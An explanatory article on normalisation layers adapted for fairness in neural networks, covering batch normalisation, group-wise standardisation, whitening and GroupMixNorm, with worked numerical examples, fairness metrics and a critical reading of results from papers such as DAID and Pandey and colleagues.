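# Normalisation layers that remove group differences inside a neural network

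## Normalisation layers, group statistics and measures of fairness

A normalisation layer shifts and rescales a neural network's internal numbers, using a mean and a standard deviation computed from the data. The best-known kind was introduced in 2015 to speed up training. Between 2021 and 2023, several research teams adapted such layers for fairness. Their versions use each person's demographic group to remove differences between groups inside the network, so that later layers receive less group information.

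These four designs differ a good deal but build on the same few formulas. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses linear regression to subtract the part of a feature that group membership predicts. *FairNorm* (Kose and Shen, 2022) standardises each group separately. *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models* (Pandey, Rai and colleagues, 2023) blends the statistics of two groups during training. *FairAdaBN* (2023) gives each group its own normalisation block inside an otherwise shared network.

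A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list and passes it to the next layer. Each entry in these lists is called a feature. In a network that processes photographs of skin, one feature might be high where the image is red and another where it has a sharp edge, though nobody chooses these meanings and many features have no obvious one. The network is trained on batches, which are small random samples of the training data. It makes predictions for a batch, a formula called the loss scores the errors, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because a batch holds many people, every feature has a mean and a variance over the batch, and normalisation uses these.

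### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, were trying to fix a nuisance of training. Whenever the early layers change, the inputs of the later layers drift, and the later layers have to readjust. Their remedy was to hold the mean and variance of each feature steady. For one feature with values x₁ to xₘ in a batch of m examples, the layer computes

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

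σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γ x̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. After the third line, the feature has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. The fourth line multiplies by γ and adds β, the scale and shift parameters, which training adjusts along with the other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because standardising alone can restrict what a layer can represent. If γ equalled the old standard deviation and β equalled the old mean, the layer would return the feature unchanged.

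The training procedure also has to account for how μ and σ depend on the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy give an example of what happens when it does not. A layer adds an adjustable constant b to a feature and then subtracts the mean, but the update rule treats that mean as fixed. Each update raises b, the subtraction cancels the increase, and the loss does not change, so b keeps growing. Normalisation therefore has to be a step inside the network that the training procedure can differentiate through. The fairness layers use the same arrangement.

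Once the model is in use, a person's result should not depend on who else is in the batch. The deployed model therefore replaces the batch statistics with fixed estimates for the whole training population. These are usually running statistics, which are moving averages of the batch means and variances kept during training. With μ and σ fixed, the four lines reduce, for each feature, to one straight-line function of x that is the same for everyone.

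### What each layer averages over

In image networks, a feature is a grid of values called a channel, with one value for each position in the picture, so there are several ways to choose which values go into one mean. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) wrote the common layers as a single formula in which only this choice varies, and later work such as *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) still defines them this way. The counts below are for a batch of 32 images, each with 64 channels of 7 by 7 positions.

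| Layer | Values that share one mean and standard deviation | Values per mean | Number of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, all images, all positions | 1,568 | 64 |
| Layer normalisation | One image, all channels, all positions | 3,136 | 32 |
| Instance normalisation | One image, one channel, all positions | 49 | 2,048 |
| Channel-group normalisation (32 sets of channels) | One image, one set of channels, all positions | 98 | 1,024 |

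The published name of the last layer, "Group Normalization", can mislead readers who know the term "group" from the fairness literature. There, a group is the people who share one value of a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age across which unequal treatment is a concern. The layer's groups are sets of neighbouring channels within one image, so it needs no information about who is in the picture and does not compare people.

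The choice of average affects accuracy. Wu and He trained the same image classifier with each type of normalisation layer, at 32 images per processor. The error rate was 23.6% with batch normalisation, 24.1% with channel-group normalisation, 25.3% with layer normalisation and 28.4% with instance normalisation. The choice also affects which information the network keeps. Ioffe and Szegedy considered computing the statistics from one example at a time, but decided against it because that discards the absolute scale of the example's features. They wanted to preserve that information, so they measured each example against the training data as a whole.

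For some tasks the loss of information is useful. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, studied networks that repaint a photograph in the style of a given painting, where instance normalisation works much better than batch normalisation. They suspected that the mean and variance of the channels carry an image's style, and that instance normalisation helps by removing it. Instance normalisation kept its advantage when they converted all the training images to the same contrast, but the advantage became much smaller when they converted the images to roughly the same style. In their account, batch normalisation centres a batch around one style, while individual images in it may keep different styles. Similarly, centring data on an average over everybody leaves each demographic group at its own distance from that average.

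### Conditional normalisation

In the layers so far, γ and β are the same for every input. Conditional normalisation makes them depend on an outside variable. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, used the painting style s as that variable:

y = γ(s) · (x − μ) / σ + β(s)

One network could then produce 32 different styles. Only about 3,000 of its roughly 1.6 million parameters were specific to any one style, and the styles shared the rest. de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, conditioned on a sentence instead. Their system answers questions about pictures, and a small extra network uses the question to predict adjustments to γ and β throughout the image network. Accuracy rose from 58.05% to 60.82%. Retraining the same parameters without access to the question reached 58.98%, so most of the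 gain came from the conditioning. The technique is still in use. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026), for instance, tests it as a way to give radar classifiers the angle between the radar and its target.

In a fairness layer the outside variable is the person's group, which can determine the mean and standard deviation, μ and σ, or the parameters γ and β. The layer of de Vries and colleagues computes μ and σ over the whole batch and varies only γ and β with the condition. A layer can also compute μ and σ over one group at a time, which makes them group statistics, and apply the same γ and β to everyone. Kose and Shen use group statistics and also give each group its own γ and β. Conditioning γ and β on the group does not by itself bring the groups closer together. If 3,000 numbers are enough to turn one painter's style into another's, a separate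 γ and β for each group can just as well push the groups apart. Which of these happens depends on what lowers the loss.

### Three fairness gaps

Write Y for the true label (1 if the applicant would repay the loan), Ŷ for the model's prediction and S for the group, here A or B. Three rates matter within each group. The positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | S), the true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S), and the false positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S). The gaps are then

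Demographic parity gap = | positive rate in A − positive rate in B |

Equal opportunity gap = | true positive rate in A − true positive rate in B |

Equalised odds gap = the equal opportunity gap combined with the same difference for false positive rates

The last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which defined equalised odds as a yes-or-no condition that the prediction must be independent of the group within each true label. People have turned this condition into a number in different ways. Pandey and colleagues add the two differences. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness, returns the larger of the two by default and their mean on request. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives the average without absolute values, so on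 a literal reading, differences of +0.2 in one rate and −0.2 in the other would average to zero and count as perfect fairness.

A hypothetical lender shows how much the measures can differ. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 50 would repay, and the lender approves 45 of them and 10 of the others. In group B, 20 would repay, and the lender approves 14 of them and 8 of the others. The approval rates are 55% and 22%, so the demographic parity gap is 0.33. The true positive rates are 90% and 70%, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.20. The false positive rates are 20% and 10%, so the equalised odds gap is 0.30 as a sum, 0.20 as a maximum and 0.15 as a mean. Readers need to know which of these definitions each paper uses before comparing equalised odds figures across papers.

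The groups in this example have different base rates: the true label is positive for 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A lender that made no mistakes would approve exactly those shares, so its equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps would be zero and its demographic parity gap would be 0.30. Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They also objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the percentages match.

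All three gaps depend only on the predictions, the labels and the groups, not on the features or how the model computes its predictions. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. A normalisation layer acts on features in the middle of the network, so it takes an argument or an experiment to show that equal feature means lead to a small fairness gap.

### Where one can intervene

Fairness methods are usually classified by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some examples more weight. In-processing changes how the model is trained, and post-processing adjusts the outputs of a trained model. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite an earlier review of 341 studies by Hort and colleagues, which classified 123 as pre-processing, 212 as in-processing and 56 as post-processing, with some evidently in more than one category.

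*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) divides in-processing methods into those that modify the architecture, the objective or the training dynamics. For normalisation layers, the distinction between architecture and objective matters most. Changing the objective usually means adding a fairness penalty, a term in the loss that grows with a measured difference between groups. Pandey and colleagues class their layer as architectural because it leaves the loss unchanged and has no penalty weight to tune. Kose and Shen combine both approaches, using a normalisation layer with penalties on its parameters.

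An architectural change can sit at the end of the network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a layer after the usual output that projects the raw predictions for a batch onto the set of predictions that satisfy a chosen fairness constraint, so it acts directly on the quantity being constrained. Post-processing also acts on the outputs, but it leaves the trained model unchanged. For example, Hardt and colleagues take a finished risk score and choose a separate cut-off for each group, which requires knowing every applicant's group when the decision is made.

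Hardt and colleagues explain that leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs fails because other inputs carry the same information. For example, Achara et al. (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, trained networks that could tell a person's sex and race from a brain scan with high accuracy.

### One feature, two groups

A small example makes the effect of ordinary normalisation concrete. Take one feature and eight people, four from each group. The group statistics are the mean and variance computed over one group only:

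μ(g) = average of x over the people in group g

σ²(g) = average of (x − μ(g))² over the same people

| | Group A | Group B | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| Mean | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.17 |
| Values after batch normalisation | −0.81, 0.12, 1.04, 1.96 | −1.27, −0.81, −0.35, 0.12 | |
| Mean after | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Standard deviation after | 1.03 | 0.52 | 1 |

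Batch normalisation subtracts 3.75 from everyone's value and divides by 2.17. The eight people now have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but group A is still centred well above group B and is still twice as spread out. The distance between the group means accounted for a third of the feature's total variance before normalisation (1.56 out of 4.69), and it still does afterwards. γ and β stretch and move both groups alike, so they cannot change that share unless γ = 0, which deletes the feature. Lu and colleagues found that trained networks also kept using the unwanted variable after batch normalisation.

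A later layer can recover the group from this gap. Three of the four members of A are above zero and three of the four members of B are below it, so the rule "above zero means A" is right for six of the eight people, while guessing would be right for four on average. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses this kind of test in defining a representation as encoding group membership if one can decode the group from it better than chance. A real layer has hundreds of features, and combining many gaps of this size can identify the group almost with certainty.

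Training can reward a model for using the gap between the groups even when the feature is useless for the task. For example, a large training set could have the same spread of values, with positive labels for 75% of group A and 25% of group B, and no connection between the feature and the label within either group. High values would still go with positive labels overall, because group A has more of both. A straight line fitted by least squares from the normalised feature to the label has a slope of 0.14, which gives an average score of 0.58 in A and 0.42 in B. Within each group, people with high values also get higher scores than people with low values, even though they are no more likely to have a positive label.

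Such a rule is a shortcut, usually defined as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the distribution of the data shifts. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) takes this definition from Geirhos and colleagues. The line above does well as long as A keeps its higher base rate. If the base rates became equal, the slope would only add error. Pandey and colleagues motivate their layer by noting that networks tend to pick up differences between group distributions because doing so raises overall performance. Kose and Shen cite two theoretical analyses that tie bias in graph neural networks, which process data such as social networks, to the distance between the groups' mean features.

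The gap makes a shortcut possible, but some networks do not use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports a test on photographs of celebrities and on chest X-rays, in which a simple linear classifier tried to recover the sensitive attribute from the last features of several trained networks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on the photographs and 0.92 on the X-rays for networks trained on the most heavily biased data. For networks trained on balanced data it scored 0.97 and 0.91, although these networks were much more accurate for the group they served worst. Deleting the direction in feature space that carried the attribute did not change how well the biased networks classified, which raises doubts about any method that works by removing group information from features. However, this deletion was done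 after training, whereas the fairness layers remove group information during training, when the later layers can still adapt.

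## Standardising each group separately

The simplest way to remove the gap between the groups is to stop using one average for everybody. Group-wise standardisation subtracts a group's own mean from a feature and divides by the group's own standard deviation. For each feature, the layer does the following:

1. It splits the batch by group.
2. It computes the mean μ(g) and the variance σ²(g) over the members of each group g.
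3. It standardises each person's value with the statistics of that person's group, gᵢ:

   x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ(gᵢ)) / √(σ²(gᵢ) + ε)

4. It puts the batch back in its original order and passes the new values to the next layer.

A scale and a shift can follow, and they cannot reopen the gap if they are the same for everyone.

In the running example, the 2 in group A becomes (2 − 5) / 2.24 = −1.34, and the other values follow in the same way.

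| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| After batch normalisation | −0.81, 0.12, 1.04, 1.96 | −1.27, −0.81, −0.35, 0.12 |
| After group-wise standardisation | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The two groups now have identical values. The 8 in group A and the 4 in group B are each the highest value in their group, and both become 1.34. Each group also has one person with a 4. Batch normalisation gives both of them 0.12, but group-wise standardisation gives the one in A −0.45 and the one in B 1.34. The later layers receive only how far each value lies from the average of the person's own group, measured in that group's standard deviations. Whether an 8 in A and a 4 in B should count as equal depends on what the feature measures.

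Neither of the earlier uses of the gap works any more. The rule "above zero means A" is now right for four of the eight people, which is no better than guessing. In the large training set with unequal base rates, the slope of the fitted line falls from 0.14 to 0, and everyone gets a score of 0.5.

The groups match exactly in this example because A's values are double B's. Adding a constant to all of a group's values, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the layer's output unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of ε. The earlier layers therefore cannot mark a group by shifting or stretching its values, and training does not favour such changes. Groups whose distributions have different shapes would still differ after standardisation.

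The layers of Pandey and colleagues and of Kose and Shen both build on this step. Kose and Shen found that it sped up training on three datasets, but they compared it with a network that had no normalisation, so the split by group may not have contributed to the speed-up.

### A deepfake detector with six groups

DAID, a more recent system, uses the layer in nearly its plain form. *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a set of additions to deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard detector flagged real faces of Black women as fake more than three times as often as real faces of white men.

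DAID combines group-wise standardisation with two other measures. One is reweighting, which makes an image count for more in the loss if the person's sex and race are rare in the training data. If women made up 40% of the images and Black people 20%, an image of a Black woman would get a weight of 1 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 12.5. The other is an alignment loss, which penalises differences between the features of two images that have the same label but show people from different groups. The normalisation step is

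ĥᵢ = (hᵢ − μ(gᵢ)) / √(σ²(gᵢ) + ε)

Here hᵢ is the list of features the network extracts from image i, and the formula applies to each feature separately. Cheng and colleagues insert their modules just before the classification head, the last part of the network, which uses the features to classify the image as real or fake. The groups are the six combinations of two sexes (male and female) and three racial categories (Asian, Black and white). The datasets lacked these labels, so the team annotated the faces, following the procedure of earlier studies. A batch holds 64 images, or about 11 per group on average, which is not many for estimating a mean and a variance.

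The team trained DAID on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated faces, and tested it on three other collections, DFDC, DFD and Celeb-DF. This is a hard test because those collections contain forgeries made in other ways. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

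### What Skew measures

For fairness, Cheng and colleagues use Skew instead of any of the three gaps defined earlier. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates:

Skew of a group = log (the group's share of the top results / the share it should have)

In their example, men are 40% of the qualified candidates but only 20% of the top 100 results. The ratio is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.69. (Their text gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm, though their definition uses the natural one.) A ratio of 2 would give +0.69, so over- and under-representation by the same factor give values of equal size and opposite sign.

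*Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper with Cheng as first author, adapted Skew to classifiers. In this version, Skew compares a group's share of the examples the model assigns to a class with the group's share of the examples truly in that class. If Black women appeared in 10% of the fake images but 20% of the images a detector flagged as fake, their Skew for "fake" would be 0.69.

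Skew can be 0 even when fairness gaps are large. The hypothetical lender approved 55 people in group A and 22 in group B, while 50 and 20 would repay. Group A makes up five sevenths of both the approved applicants and those who would repay, so the Skew for approval is 0 for both groups. But the true positive rate was 90% for group A and 70% for group B. Skew misses this gap because each group received 10% more approvals than it had applicants who would repay, and Skew counts wrong and right approvals equally.

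For DAID, Cheng and colleagues report one positive Skew figure per dataset, where 0 is perfectly fair, and put the exact calculation in a supplement. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing versions of the detector than for judging how unequal any one version is.

### How much the normalisation contributed

Cheng and colleagues added the parts of DAID step by step to CADDM, a deepfake detector from 2023. Lower Skew and higher AUC are better.

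| Version | DFDC Skew | DFDC AUC | DFD Skew | DFD AUC | Celeb-DF Skew | Celeb-DF AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADDM alone | 2.183 | 63.77 | 0.547 | 88.59 | 0.391 | 81.75 |
| With reweighting | 1.719 | 64.94 | 0.295 | 89.63 | 0.340 | 83.07 |
| With reweighting and normalisation | 1.574 | 65.96 | 0.274 | 90.67 | 0.319 | 83.98 |
| Full DAID | 1.460 | 66.85 | 0.263 | 91.15 | 0.289 | 84.39 |

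Adding normalisation to reweighting lowered Skew and raised AUC by about one point on all three datasets. Most of the fairness gain came from reweighting, though, which accounted for 76% of the combined reduction in Skew on DFDC, 92% on DFD and 71% on Celeb-DF. The combined gain in AUC was split more evenly, with 50% to 59% coming from reweighting.

Cheng and colleagues did not test normalisation alone, and the order of the steps probably matters. On DFDC, the alignment loss cut Skew by 0.433 when it was the only addition, but by just 0.079 when reweighting and normalisation were already in place. Normalisation might likewise do more alone than the 0.145 it contributed after reweighting. However, the table gives single figures without a margin of error, and each version was trained on one dataset before the three tests. A lucky training run could improve all three results at once, so their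 agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

With CADDM, the full system beat all 13 detectors in the comparison on both measures. It also improved three other base networks on every dataset and added little training time, with one of these networks taking 243 minutes to train instead of 233. But these results are for the full system, not its individual parts.

The paper's more ambitious claim, that making a detector fairer causes it to generalise better, is also of little use for judging normalisation, because the team tested it by reweighting the loss. They trained two networks with and without a weighted loss and found an average AUC gain of 2.35 points (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 2.80), after accounting for the group and the choice of network. Reweighting could also have raised AUC directly, by making the network learn more from rare kinds of faces, rather than by making it fairer.

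Lu, Li and colleagues came closer to testing matching alone, using the same training dataset, three test sets and six groups. One of their baselines was a detector with a single addition, a penalty that pulls the groups' mean features together just before the classifier. Their fairness measure, which grows as the groups' false positive rates move away from the overall rate, fell from 19.61 to 18.03 on Celeb-DF, from 19.37 to 17.82 on DFD and from 52.04 to 49.24 on DFDC. AUC rose by less than one point on each test set. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they apply only loosely to a normalisation layer because the penalty matches means but not variances and acts through the loss.

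Their own method, FairReL, gets much larger reductions, partly by aligning group means separately for real and fake images. When they dropped this separation, AUC on DFDC fell from 66.34 to 62.54. DAID's normalisation pools a group's real and fake images. A layer that runs on new images could not separate them by true label, because predicting that label is the detector's task.

### Which statistics apply at test time

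The main text of the DAID paper does not state which means and variances the layer uses at test time. It describes the step as operating on batch statistics, but in a discussion of training overhead. The layer could keep running statistics for each group, which requires knowing the group of every face the detector checks. It could instead use one set of statistics for everybody, but then the classifier would receive different inputs from those it trained on. In the running example, the 8 in A and the 4 in B would both have been 1.34 in training, but would become 1.96 and 0.12 at test time.

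The paper's formula for the loss suggests a third possibility, that the classifier is trained on h, the features before normalisation. Such a classifier would need no group statistics. But this does not fit the ablation. The version with only reweighting and normalisation has no alignment loss, so the normalised features could affect training only as input to the classifier. Anyone reproducing DAID has to settle this point. Cheng and colleagues list the need for demographic annotations as a limitation. FairReL needs them only during training.

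### Whitening by group

Group-wise standardisation treats every feature separately, so it does not touch the correlations between features. Suppose that the eight people have a second feature and that the layer has already standardised both features within each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Second feature | −0.45, −1.34, 1.34, 0.45 | 0.45, 1.34, −1.34, −0.45 |
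| Product of the two | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |

Each feature has the same four values in both groups. But the correlation between the features is 0.6 in group A and −0.6 in group B. A later layer that can compute or approximate their product can therefore identify everyone's group.

Whitening is the natural extension. It replaces the separate standard deviations with the group's covariance matrix Σ(g), which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair:

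ĥᵢ = Σ(g)^(−1/2) (hᵢ − μ(g))

After whitening, every feature has variance 1 and every pair of features has correlation 0. *Switchable Whitening for Deep Representation Learning* (2019) describes whitening single images, which gives them all the same covariance matrix, whereas standardising would match only the variances. In the example, whitening each group separately turns both groups into the same four points, (−1.41, 0), (0, −1.41), (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), so the product of the two coordinates is 0 for everyone.

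*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) supports matching covariances as well as means, though it studies fair PCA rather than normalisation layers. Fair PCA projects data onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the groups have equal means. In an illustration with two groups whose covariances differed strongly, the groups were still easy to tell apart after this projection. A variant that also brings the covariances closer together hid group membership and led to fairer decisions by non-linear classifiers. This variant has to remove further dimensions, while whitening keeps them all and rescales them.

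Whitening needs far more data than standardising. With 512 features, a group has 512 variances but 131,328 different entries in its covariance matrix, too many to estimate from 11 images. *Switchable Whitening for Deep Representation Learning* handles a similar problem by dividing the channels into sets and whitening each set separately, which doesn't remove correlations between sets. In *Group Whitening* (2020), "group" also means a set of channels.

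Even with enough data, whitening does not always give better results than standardisation. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compared the two as preprocessing for three methods of fitting a final linear classifier, using statistics computed over all the data together. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the species, whitening raised accuracy for the worst-performing group with all three methods. On the other datasets the differences were not statistically significant, except for one method on a language task, where whitening lowered that accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

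## Mixing the statistics of two groups during training

Plain group-wise standardisation normally requires each person's group label at deployment as well as during training. GroupMixNorm, which Pandey and colleagues first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, avoids this because it is used only during training. It standardises each group separately, then gives everyone in the batch the same new mean and standard deviation, each a random mixture of the two groups' values. The features stay close to their original scale, so later layers can still use them when GroupMixNorm is switched off at deployment.

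### The algorithm

For a training batch with two groups, A and B, the layer does the following:

1. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature within each group.
2. It draws a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from the Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution.
3. It forms a mixed mean m and a mixed standard deviation s for each feature:

   m = λ μ(A) + (1 − λ) μ(B)

   s = λ σ(A) + (1 − λ) σ(B)

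4. It standardises each person's value with the statistics of that person's group, then applies the mixed ones:

   x̂ᵢ = s · (xᵢ − μ(gᵢ)) / σ(gᵢ) + m

At inference, the layer returns its input unchanged. The mixed statistics s and m replace the scale and shift parameters γ and β, but they are computed from the batch, so the layer has no learned parameters. In Pandey and colleagues' formulas, the same mixing weight applies to every feature and every person in the batch. They mix two groups at a time and say only that the method extends easily to attributes with more groups.

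In the running example, a weight of 0.9 on group A gives a mixed mean of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.75 and a mixed standard deviation of 0.9 × 2.24 + 0.1 × 1.12 = 2.12. The 8 in group A and the 4 in group B both have a standardised value of 1.34, so both become 2.12 × 1.34 + 4.75 = 7.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Training, λ = 0.9 | 1.9, 3.8, 5.7, 7.6 | 1.9, 3.8, 5.7, 7.6 |
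| Training, λ = 0.1 | 1.1, 2.2, 3.3, 4.4 | 1.1, 2.2, 3.3, 4.4 |
| Inference | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

With these settings, the layer rarely mixes the two groups' statistics evenly. The weight λ is drawn from Beta(α, α), a symmetric distribution whose shape depends on α. At α = 1 all weights are equally likely, and below 1 they concentrate near 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, 81% of draws fall within 0.1 of either end, 64% fall within 0.01, and only one in ten lies between 0.25 and 0.75. In most batches, the layer therefore leaves one group almost unchanged and gives the other group nearly the same statistics as the first. With λ = 0.9, group A's values shrink by 5% while group B's nearly double.

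### Why the layer might matter after it is off

With the layer off, the group means in the example are 5 and 2.5 again. Nothing removes this gap at inference, so it is puzzling that the deployed model is fairer. Pandey and colleagues say the benefit comes from the network learning features that do not vary with the sensitive attribute, but they do not explain how this happens. The formulas suggest a likely explanation, but it is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

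The mixed mean equals μ(B) + λ(μ(A) − μ(B)), so it moves at random between the two group means from one batch to the next. The standard deviation of λ is 0.46, so the standard deviation of this shift is 0.46 times the gap between the group means, or 1.14 in the example. The person at the top of either group gets a value close to 8 in some batches and close to 4 in others, while the true label stays the same. If a later layer relies on the feature, its predictions for the same person will vary between batches, which raises the loss. The layer also cannot use the gap to lower the loss, because the two groups have the same mean within every batch. Training therefore favours a network that shrinks the gap or ignores it.

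The effect is easy to calculate when the next layer computes a score as a weighted sum of the features and the loss is the squared error. Let wⱼ be the weight on feature j and Δⱼ the gap between the group means of that feature. Compared with fixing λ at one half, the random shift adds

0.21 × (Σ wⱼ Δⱼ)²

to the expected loss, where 0.21 is the variance of λ. (If the groups have different standard deviations, there is a second term of the same kind.) The sum Σ wⱼ Δⱼ is also the difference between the groups' average scores once the layer is off. In this simple case, the layer therefore acts as a hidden penalty on that difference. Both networks that Pandey and colleagues tested have a GroupMixNorm layer directly before the output layer, so their scores have this form until the final conversion into probabilities.

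This pressure is fairly weak for a feature that is useful within both groups. Suppose the score depends on one such feature, and the two groups have the same standard deviation but means one standard deviation apart. The best weight with the random shift is 83% of the best weight without it, so most of the difference between the groups would return at inference. But a network with many features can combine them so that their shifts cancel, because all features share the same λ, and then the group differences in the score cancel too.

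*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) distinguishes targeted augmentations from domain-invariant ones. A targeted augmentation randomises features that depend on the source of the data and are only spuriously linked to the label, but preserves source-dependent features that are reliable. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises both kinds of feature. If each group is treated as a source, GroupMixNorm is closer to a domain-invariant augmentation, because it randomises every difference in mean and standard deviation, whether or not the difference is informative.

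### MixStyle and the question of gradients

GroupMixNorm has the same form as MixStyle, an earlier layer for a different problem. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed MixStyle, in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, to help image classifiers work on kinds of images missing from their training data. Channel means and standard deviations had been found to carry an image's style, so they mixed these statistics between pairs of images to simulate new styles. Like GroupMixNorm, MixStyle draws its weights from Beta(0.1, 0.1) and is off at test time. But it computes statistics for single images, draws a separate weight for each image, and acts in only about half of the training steps.

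A layer present only in training can change how the finished network behaves. Zhou and colleagues used PACS, a set of 9,991 paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. They trained on three of these kinds and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% when they mixed the statistics of random pairs of images, and to 83.7% when each pair came from two different kinds. Pairs of the same kind gave only 80.4%, so most of the gain depended on mixing across kinds. Accuracy on new images of the three training kinds did not fall. *FedAlign* (2025) applies the same mixing in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

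Zhou and colleagues also found that the effect of MixStyle depends on where it is placed. Applying it after each of the first three of the network's four blocks gave 82.8% accuracy, but also adding it after the fourth cut accuracy to 75.6%, below the plain network. They explain that the channel means in the last block carry information about the label, which mixing destroys. GroupMixNorm is also placed close to the output, but it does less damage there because it mixes only group averages, so people keep their positions within their group. However, when base rates differ between groups, the group averages can also carry information about the label.

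The two methods may also differ in how they treat gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. MixStyle treats the means and standard deviations as constants when it computes gradients. A longer version of the paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), explains that this prevents the network from erasing the effect of the augmentation. Pandey and colleagues do not specify whether they also treat the group statistics as constants.

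If the explanation above is right, it matters whether gradients flow through the statistics. Suppose that higher values of a feature raise the score and that group A has the higher mean. When λ is near 1, both groups get roughly A's mean and the scores are too high. When λ is near 0, both get roughly B's mean and the scores are too low. If gradients flow through the statistics, the correction lowers μ(A) in the first case and raises μ(B) in the second, which closes the gap. If the statistics are treated as constants, the correction pushes both groups' features down in the first case and up in the second. The earlier layers then get no consistent signal to close the gap, and only the later layers can adapt to it. Zhou and colleagues needed to preserve the differences between styles because their method uses them to create new styles. A fairness layer is meant to remove group differences, which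 is a reason to let the gradients through.

### Results on Adult and CelebA

Pandey and colleagues tested the layer on a table of census records and on a collection of photographs.

| | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 50,000 people from the 1994 US census | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities |
| Task | Predict an income of at least $50,000 | Predict wavy hair |
| Sensitive attribute | Sex | Sex |
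| Make-up of the positive class | 15% women | 18% men |
| Network | Four layers, with 50 features in each hidden layer | ResNet-18, a standard image network, plus two further layers |
| Position of GroupMixNorm | After every layer except the last | Between the two further layers |
| Batch size | 1,000 | 128 |
| Passes through the training data | 10 | 100 |

On Adult, they ran the experiment ten times with 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They say they split the data at random for each pass. Taken literally, this would put test examples from one pass into the training data of another and inflate the results. The wording is probably a slip, because they followed the protocol of *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021), which uses a new split for each run.

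They compared the layer with a plain classifier and three other methods:

- Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions, and trains the classifier to make this guess harder.
- Fair Mixup interpolates between people from different groups. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the path from one group to the other, and f(t) is the average prediction at that point, the method penalises the total change ∫ |f′(t)| dt. This is always at least as large as the difference between the two groups' average predictions.
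- Representation neutralisation, from Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, starts from a trained network and freezes its encoder, the part that extracts features. It then retrains the remaining layers on the average features of two people who have the same label but belong to different groups.

Fair Mixup and representation neutralisation thus blend individual people, whereas GroupMixNorm blends only group statistics.

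Most of the results appear only as plots, so exact comparisons are impossible. The main number given in the text is for Adult, where GroupMixNorm reached an average precision of 0.77, with gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all below 0.03. Average precision measures how well a model ranks people. For each person with a positive label, it takes the share of positive labels among everyone ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.24 on Adult, where 24% of people are high earners.

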